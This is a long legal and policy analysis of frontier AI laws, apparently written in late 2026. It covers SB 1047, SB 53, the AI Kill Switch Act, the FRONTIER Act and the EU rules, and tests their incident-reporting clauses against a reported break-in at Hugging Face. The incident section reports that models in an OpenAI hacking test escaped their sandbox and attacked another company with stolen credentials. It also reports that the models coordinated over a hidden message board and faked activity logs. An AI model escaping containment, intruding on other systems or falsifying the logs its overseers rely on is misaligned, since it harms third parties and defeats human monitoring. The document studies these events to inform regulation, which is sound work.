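Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model or restrict its availability on the market, and can fine a provider that refuses. The article sets no minimum death toll and doesn't require imminent danger.

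These powers suit a model that European customers are already using, although a recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The powers don't clearly allow the Commission to stop a training run in California or a company's internal use of its own model. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk, the Commission can also request measures to reduce it, which might give the Commission more influence inside the company.

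#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It is the closest of the federal proposals to SB 1047 because it would require companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from responding, cut off users and shut the model down. It would cover companies that offer a powerful model through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

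The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. In the hospital example, an earlier version without the fault could save both groups of patients.

The secretary could order action only after a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage would count. So would sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding an action from a monitoring system, even if no harm resulted. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

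The company would still carry out the shutdown itself. The bill wouldn't give officials direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so an order would be only as effective as the developer's own shutdown mechanism. The bill's definition also excludes developers that only publish weights, and companies wouldn't be required to be able to stop training. In August, Lieu argued for the bill by citing unauthorized hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

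The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't have covered the attack. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent has left that environment once it enters another company's systems. That reply is weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

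Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the attack. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the attack, which suggests that the sponsors had started earlier. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the better objection that it is "very unlikely" the government could immediately use such a law to deal with a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face attack supports his view. Officials can't order a shutdown until they know whose model to stop, and Roll Call's account indicates that Hugging Face reported an attack by an autonomous agent before the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible.

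#### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use before an incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would have to find in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, though a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days, would need only a preliminary determination. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could seek a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The summary lists no separate duty to maintain the technical means of stopping a model.

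The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of great harm, so the risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. On this reading, the secretary could stop a training run because of what the finished model might do. A developer would reply that "imminent" must narrow this power somehow, or Congress would have had no reason to include it.

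According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge of the federal district court in Washington, even if the Commerce Department had already found an imminent risk. Going to court would guard against political abuse of the power, but it would take time. If an agent were already spreading through other companies' networks, the developer would probably have to act before a court could.

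The government needed none of these laws to bring about the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on both after the government learned, by the company's account, that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Roll Call). Access stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

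Anthropic could stop these models because they ran as a service it controlled. If it had been able to shut off access more selectively, its American customers could have kept using them. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a future administration would need a different justification to use export controls like this again.

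## Which incidents must be reported

An incident reporting rule determines which events short of a catastrophe a developer must report to the state. Requiring reports of injuries works if small injuries come before large ones. But a model might deceive its developer or break out of tests for months before it hurts anyone, and injury reports would then come too late. SB 1047 and SB 53 use different warning signs.

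SB 1047's final text would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An event could qualify in four ways:

- a model autonomously did something other than at a user's request;
- somebody stole, misused or accidentally released a model's weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- somebody used a model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

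SB 1047 would have required a developer to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The 72 hours would have started when the developer learned of the incident or had good reason to believe it had happened.

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". In AGORA's copy, the term covers:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
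- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. The clauses on weights and loss of control require an injury, but a minor injury to one person is enough. A developer would probably have to report an incident in which a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignored a stop command and broke a worker's wrist, but probably not one in which the same model spent a week inside a bank's network without hurting anyone.

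Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident, so an escaped model that seems about to cause an accident wouldn't trigger it unless the model had already injured somebody or deceived its developer.

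### The amendment of September 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents. Legislators made several changes in response to opponents, including narrowing certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). This presumably refers to the clauses on model weights and loss of control.

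The change matters most for theft. If a foreign spy copies the weights of a developer's best model, the weights clause requires no report until somebody is hurt. By then it is too late for the state to warn likely targets, and the developer may never learn of an injury that the stolen copy caused abroad.

The legislature's findings support both a narrow and a broad rule. One finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which fits a narrow rule about injuries to the public. Another describes it as a way to help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, which supports a broader rule because that may happen long before anyone is injured. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* described the purpose as letting governments step in before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". A report of one injury can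 serve that purpose if the catastrophe starts small, but with a pathogen, the first injury may mean that the catastrophe has already begun.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The two models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

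According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from computer to computer through the company's research network until they reached one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing it helped to hold on 10 August.

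At that hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, attributed the attack to an unusual combination of an unreleased and highly persistent model, reduced safeguards, and an improvised channel through which agents in separate test runs passed information to each other (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agents had reached its own customers' data, or that they had reached Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale.

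Later in August, the research nonprofit METR published an independent report. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found the message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. The public record is therefore weakest on what OpenAI knew and when, and a reporting deadline depends on both.

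### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the incident had not met SB 53's threshold. He stressed that no human had directed the intrusion, and that the state knew about it and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta only because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. He didn't go through the definition clause by clause, but it is fairly clear how most of the clauses apply to the incident.

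Neither the weights clause nor the clause on loss of control applies, because nobody was injured. This is true whatever files the agents reached, and whether or not OpenAI lost control in the legal sense. Lindsay declined to say whether it had, because OpenAI's investigation was still under way.

The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct fits two of SB 53's three pathways to catastrophe. But the known damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk can "materialize" in a smaller harm than people feared, so that an attack that could have killed sixty people but killed five would count. That reading differs from the committee's background paper, which describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily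 injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, described the threshold at the hearing as fifty deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The actual threshold is lower, because a loss of control that injures even one person must be reported. The difference didn't matter in the Hugging Face incident, but it could matter in the next one if developers share her understanding.

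### Whether the deception clause applied

SB 53's exclusion covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behavior is deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so on a literal reading, a model that deceived OpenAI during the test was outside the exclusion. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

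The faked logs are the best evidence of deception. If OpenAI used those logs to monitor its agents, faking them would be a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. The escape alone is weaker evidence because a model can exploit a software flaw without misleading anyone.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lindsay told the hearing that the attack was a real-world example of AI carrying out an entire cyberattack autonomously, which supports the view that such models could do far greater damage. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers development as well as deployment, so OpenAI wouldn't settle the matter by replying that the test conditions didn't resemble normal use and that its released products have safeguards the test lacked.

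Snow spoke before METR published its findings about the logs. In September, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves open whether this incident involved deception. OpenAI had a respectable case for not reporting the incident, but it was less clear than the public discussion suggested.

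### The same incident under other rules

SB 1047's wording fits the break-in much better. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the sandbox. The models acted other than at a user's request, and the sandbox, a technical control, failed. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack "demonstrably increased" the risk of critical harm. It might have argued that the attack only revealed an existing danger, and that the risk fell once the company repaired the sandbox. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because nearly every safety incident reveals an existing weakness, so accepting it would have left the reporting duty with little to cover.

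New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's four kinds of incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. If it had been in force in July, the same question about deception would have come up. The act's first version, like SB 1047, counted a model's autonomous behavior as an incident if no user had requested it. New York dropped that wording, which would probably have covered the break-in.

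The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines according to the kind of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and models copying their own weights out, so it covers the break-in without requiring anyone to predict a catastrophe. The Act's research exemption might cover the unreleased model, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

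OpenAI published its first account on 21 July. The table uses that date, the latest possible, as the day OpenAI discovered its models' involvement.

| Text | Deadline for an incident like this | Latest date for a report | Does it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | 24 July | Probably |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 5 August | No, according to the state; the deception clause is arguable |
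| RAISE Act, final version (not yet in force) | 72 hours | 24 July | As under SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 26 July | Probably, unless the research exemption applies |

OpenAI's public account came before all of these dates, so California would have learned little more about the July attack under a broader rule. Such a rule might have been more useful before the attack. Snow said OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks leading up to it but hadn't fixed the problem in time. Under SB 1047, those events could have started the 72-hour period in May or June if they showed a greater risk of critical harm.

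A report in June might not have prevented the attack. An official who received it would have needed to recognize its importance, and Snow's office was still writing procedures for such cases in August. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer whose model has attacked a company to warn that company.

### Proposals to change the rule

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which calls the company the first major laboratory to seek changes to SB 53.

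OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's definition of these incidents, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

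Because the definition says "could", it would cover attacks that failed or hurt nobody. But it follows the Hugging Face attack so closely that it might not cover the next one. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential information would seem to fall outside the definition. So would an agent that broke out of its sandbox but stayed within its developer's own network, although this is an obvious warning sign.

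The quoted passage also asks for monitoring but doesn't specify what a developer would have to report. Monitoring would still fix a weakness in SB 53. The law's 15-day reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can avoid having to report them.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, warned that the proposal could burden smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition. He also accepted that more advanced models may need such safeguards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection depends on who would have to comply. Few small companies train models above 10^26 FLOP today, but more will if training gets cheaper.

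OpenAI's request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no amendment to the reporting rule appears to have passed in time. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's responded when Politico asked about it. Wiener had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work wasn't finished. In early September, he and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading laboratories to agree on a pace of development that third parties could verify (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). The three legislators said such an agreement wouldn't replace government action.

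On 18 September, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Bauer-Kahan's committee scheduled a hearing on SB 53's results for 27 October. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes legislators questioning company executives and experts. That week, Senator Josh Becker announced a bill that would make large developers devote a set share of their research to safety, publish the amount and accept independent verification (KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026). As described, the bill concerns spending, not incident reports.

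California published its recommendations for legislation on 18 November. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). The legislature will have to make any change to the reporting rule in its new session.

### Injuries or near misses

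A broad rule could produce more reports than officials can use. AI agents often do things nobody asked for, and most of these events are trivial. If developers had to report every one, officials might miss a serious warning among thousands of reports about deleted files. Limiting reports to events that cause injury avoids this problem because few events qualify and there is little doubt about which ones do.

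Early reports can also be wrong or dangerous. Three weeks after OpenAI's first account, Lindsay still couldn't give the legislators a legal classification of the attack. A detailed report about an unknown software flaw could help criminals if it leaked before engineers fixed the flaw. SB 53 already reduces these risks by exempting incident reports from public records requests, letting developers amend reports when they learn more, and requiring the state's yearly summary, due from January 2027, to be anonymized.

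A duty to report failed tests might also discourage companies from running difficult ones. Lindsay argued that the attack was a reason to test more safely, not to test less. The deception clause exempts tests that deliberately provoke deception, and a broader rule could keep that exemption while requiring a report whenever a model reaches someone else's systems.

The best argument for reporting near misses is that it can prompt other companies to look for their own. After OpenAI disclosed its own near misses, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs, which it might not have done otherwise, and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access,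 and the organizations had names similar to those of the fictional targets. Guru also said that one of the models wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require it.

Companies have not disclosed every incident voluntarily. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents in September to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company hadn't made public. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in November that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A state office could handle 80 reports, so the fear of overload justifies defining near misses carefully but not excluding them.

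Bonta made the remark when he sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. He also said the company had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The suit gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents they don't have to disclose, so California can't count on voluntary disclosures continuing. Bauer-Kahan had told the August hearing that these disclosures were probably more useful to the state than what SB 53 would bring in.

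## How SB 1047 was amended and vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and an early version passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1. By the end of August the bill was weaker in most respects, yet the second Senate vote was closer. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate then passed it by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's entry on the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

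Over those months, legislators rewrote the bill's account of the danger, the standard that developers had to meet, and the arrangements for overseeing them.

| Text | The danger | What the developer had to do | Main overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | A "hazardous capability" | Reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had one, or adopt safeguards | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
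| Early June | A "hazardous capability" | Give reasonable assurance that the model had none, or adopt safeguards | The same division |
| Assembly committee version, June | A "critical harm" that a model causes or enables | Adopt a protocol giving reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | The same division, under a five-member board in the Government Operations Agency |
| Final text, August | A "critical harm" that a model causes or materially enables | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Attorney general, with the agency and a nine-member board setting some rules |

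### From hazardous capability to critical harm

In the bill's text of 16 April, a hazardous capability was a model's capability "to be used to enable" any of the listed harms, and a critical harm was a harm on that list. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the bill alternated between the two terms, and the committee rewrote the provisions around a model's capability to "cause or enable" critical harms. It presented this as a simplification and didn't say that anyone had asked for it.

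The new wording still changed the scenario. The earlier phrase described a capability "to be used", which implies a user, so it fits the cult member better than a model acting alone, even though the list already included autonomous crime. The word "cause" can also cover a model that nobody directed.

The amendments also gave safeguards more weight. Under the April version, training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not by itself have removed a hazardous capability. Under the final text, the developer's testing procedure takes safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a model that reliably refuses such requests might pose no unreasonable risk.

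The June rewrite also removed the earlier ban on starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee's version required developers only to take "other reasonable measures" against such risks. The committee did not explain the change in its analysis.

### From ruling out danger to taking care

The March text exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they could make a positive safety determination, which meant ruling out any hazardous capability in a model. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. It argued that developers had to make the determination before training a model but couldn't know what the model could do until they had trained it.

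The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied that the coalition had misread the bill. It said a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination, and one that couldn't was free to train the model with safeguards in place. The committee expected that most developers would not be able to make the determination.

Legislators changed the text anyway, renaming the determination a "limited duty exemption" in April and making it optional. By early June a developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability, and the bill specified that this didn't mean practical certainty. The coalition repeated its complaint.

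The Assembly committee then removed the exemption, which opponents had attacked as unusable. It did so partly because the bill assumed that models above a certain amount of compute were inherently risky, and the committee saw little sense in exempting some of them altogether. The coalition would not have welcomed this reasoning, and the amended bill placed duties on every developer of a covered model.

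In August, legislators replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". This shifted the test from whether there was good reason to think the model safe to how the developer had behaved. A laboratory that ran every test experts recommend and still missed its model's ability to break into power companies would have given a wrong assurance, but it may well have taken reasonable care. A careful company could therefore build a dangerous model and still meet the final standard. The bill kept its separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which applied however careful the developer had been.

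It is hard to say who was responsible for this change. The reasonable care standard fits the approach Anthropic was promoting that summer, in which courts judge developers after something has gone wrong. But it is also the ordinary standard in negligence law, so any lawyer working on the bill could have suggested it.

### The end of the Frontier Model Division

The Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, would have reviewed developers' certifications, advised the attorney general and published anonymized incident reports. It would also have described the kinds of AI event likely to amount to a state of emergency, and an advisory committee would have told the governor when proclaiming one might be necessary. These duties suggest a catastrophe that develops within days, like a wildfire, while the government still has time to respond.

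At first the division gained powers. The Future of Life Institute wanted either the division or independent auditors to check developers' compliance. In June, the Assembly committee made independent audits mandatory from 2028, put the division in charge of accrediting the auditors and let it update the compute thresholds. To keep the division's work fair, the committee placed it under a board with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. The committee also weakened the division's guidance by requiring developers only to consider it, where previously they had to implement it.

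On 23 July, Anthropic sent Assemblymember Buffy Wicks a letter listing changes that could lead it to support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). It asked legislators to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Developers would write their own safety plans, and the law would hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company considered the division's guidance, combined with enforcement before any harm, too inflexible for a young field.

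The August amendments removed the division from the bill and limited enforcement before harm occurred. The June version had let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for a violation alone, but the final text also required harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general would also receive the statements and reports meant for the division. The Government Operations Agency would take over the thresholds and the rules for auditors, and the summary at the head of the final text mentions no emergency role for the agency.

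Two changes went in the opposite direction. The audits would begin in 2026, two years earlier than the Assembly committee had proposed. The board grew to nine members, with seats reserved for experts in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Unlike the seats in the June version, these three correspond closely to the bill's main routes to catastrophe.

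The threat of having to pay damages may deter a company from risking a $600 million cyberattack, but it adds little deterrence when the harm, as in a pandemic, would bankrupt the company several times over.

Anthropic requested changes to the bill in July, and legislators acted on several of them within weeks. Wiener publicly acknowledged that the August amendments took the company's concerns into account, though he didn't grant all its requests. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It still objected to the agency's power over audits. In the letter, which ThePrint quotes, the company said it wasn't certain but concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

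Other critics were also pressing for changes, so the record doesn't show that Anthropic's letter was decisive. A group of Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom too, but their letter is very unlikely to have prompted the amendments, because they sent it on 15 August, the day the amended bill left its last Assembly committee.

### How cost entered the bill

Until at least mid-April, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. As training methods improved, this second test would have covered models trained with less compute.

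The trade coalition objected that nobody could tell what this test meant in practice. The Senate committee partly agreed and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. By early June the bill no longer included the performance test and covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

Wiener had been assuring critics that the bill affected only a handful of developers training models at that cost, and the amendment wrote that limit into the text. It also removed the part of the definition based on a model's capabilities, leaving only size and cost, which Newsom later criticized.

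### Three separate objections

Opponents often conflated three independent claims: that the catastrophes were speculative, that the federal government should handle threats to national security, and that liability would harm open-weight models. For example, someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary should oppose a federal law too, but OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI.

When the Chamber of Progress dismissed the threats the bill addressed as speculative fiction, the Senate committee pointed to a one-sentence statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies the bill would have regulated, both signed it.

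Two more signatories, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also endorsed the bill itself. Hinton called its approach "very sensible" and wanted legislation "with real teeth", and Bengio considered it a major step toward what he had recommended to legislators. Their support shows that serious researchers shared the fear, though it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophes were.

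The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, came closer to offering evidence by quoting METR, which had done early safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. METR said it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. This is a good reason to test new models, as the bill required, but a weaker reason to believe that any particular model is dangerous.

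Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in his bill, such as shutting down the electric grid and building a chemical weapon. "It's not science fiction at all," he said. Both examples involve people misusing a model, so his answer did not address loss of control, which the Chamber of Progress had mocked as "machines run amok". Anthropic took a middle position in July, treating the catastrophes as still hypothetical but supporting a law that would deter them.

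**Federal responsibility.** The trade coalition wanted national consistency. It noted that President Biden's executive order already required reports on powerful models, and it asked California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute finished its work on standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI said the bill created an uncertain legal environment, according to ThePrint.

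Federal regulation has advantages, since state officials can't readily see classified intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon, and a developer could face fifty sets of state rules. But states regulate chemical plants whose worst accidents would be national disasters, so the size of a danger doesn't by itself make it a federal matter. Wiener replied that joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt. He was right about Congress, and the executive order that opponents cited as the alternative lasted less than four months after the veto.

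The final bill partly addressed this objection. It would have required developers to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

**Open-weight models.** The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights, because they might be liable for uses they couldn't control. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, wrote to Wiener that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development (ThePrint). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that it would hurt open-source work and academic research.

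Legislators limited the shutdown duty in response to such concerns, and they repeatedly changed the point at which responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned a model. In early June, responsibility passed when fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The Assembly committee replaced that percentage with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations, and the final text added the $10 million cost condition.

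The committee openly doubted that developers could carry this much responsibility. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens:

13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65,000,000

An outsider could therefore change a model using as little as one 65-millionth of the data used to train it, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. The committee said it wasn't clear that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

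This calculation supports both sides, because it makes the developer's burden look unfair but also shows how easily someone could remove the safeguards from published weights. The main disagreement was over whether that risk should fall on the developer that chose to publish or on the person who retrains the model to help with an attack.

Members of Congress from Newsom's own party shared some of these doubts. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a series of letters on the bill. On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener, citing a federal report on open-weight models and supporting some of the bill's provisions. A 19 August letter to the Assembly's speaker acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic structure.

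### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the federal objection outright. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". He also rejected the strongest version of the speculation objection, agreeing with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message doesn't mention open-weight models or liability.

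Newsom mainly objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation and ignored their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

Newsom's concern about small, specialized models, such as those trained on genetic sequences, was reasonable. But it is a reason to extend a law to more models, and his veto left the large ones uncovered too. The bill also gave some coverage to small models, because it protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one below the threshold.

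Newsom also complained that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A law built on those criteria would be well suited to accidents but would miss much of the misuse and loss of control that SB 1047 was written to prevent. It would closely scrutinize the model that sets drug doses in the hospital, which is a high-risk environment. But the cult member asks his questions at home, through the same service that other customers use to plan holidays, and a model that copies itself out of a laboratory during training hasn't been deployed anywhere.

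The message adds that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is true only in that the duties covered the whole model. Developers didn't have to assess each function separately, and a model that most people use for simple tasks can still give someone dangerous help.

Newsom wanted regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. That was a reasonable demand when no model had caused anything like a critical harm. But SB 1047 would have supplied some of that evidence by requiring developers to test their models and record the results.

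Newsom's central argument closely resembles the trade coalition's. In the spring, the coalition wrote that the bill equated a model's size with its risk and that smaller models could be much more dangerous than larger ones. In June, it objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Newsom made both points in his September veto message. He may have taken them from the coalition, but they were common in the debate. The message gives only the reasons he chose to publish, so it can't show how much weight he gave to the letters from companies and representatives.

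On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading figures in AI, including Fei-Fei Li, to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

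## How its successors were written in California, New York, Illinois and Congress

Senator Wiener introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first, it only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Both ideas came from SB 1047. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. In July, Wiener turned it into a frontier AI bill by adding requirements for safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reports. By then, the experts Newsom had enlisted after vetoing SB 1047 had published their advice.

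### What the experts advised

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, was led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had opposed SB 1047. The report advised California to make developers disclose their safety practices, to have outsiders assess the risks, to protect whistleblowers and to collect reports of harmful incidents. It offered principles for legislators and didn't endorse a particular bill.

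The report helped Wiener answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. If nobody outside the companies knew how dangerous the models were, the state could start by requiring the companies to publish what they knew. This advice shaped the duties in SB 53 more than the bill's legal definition of a catastrophe, because the experts didn't draft one.

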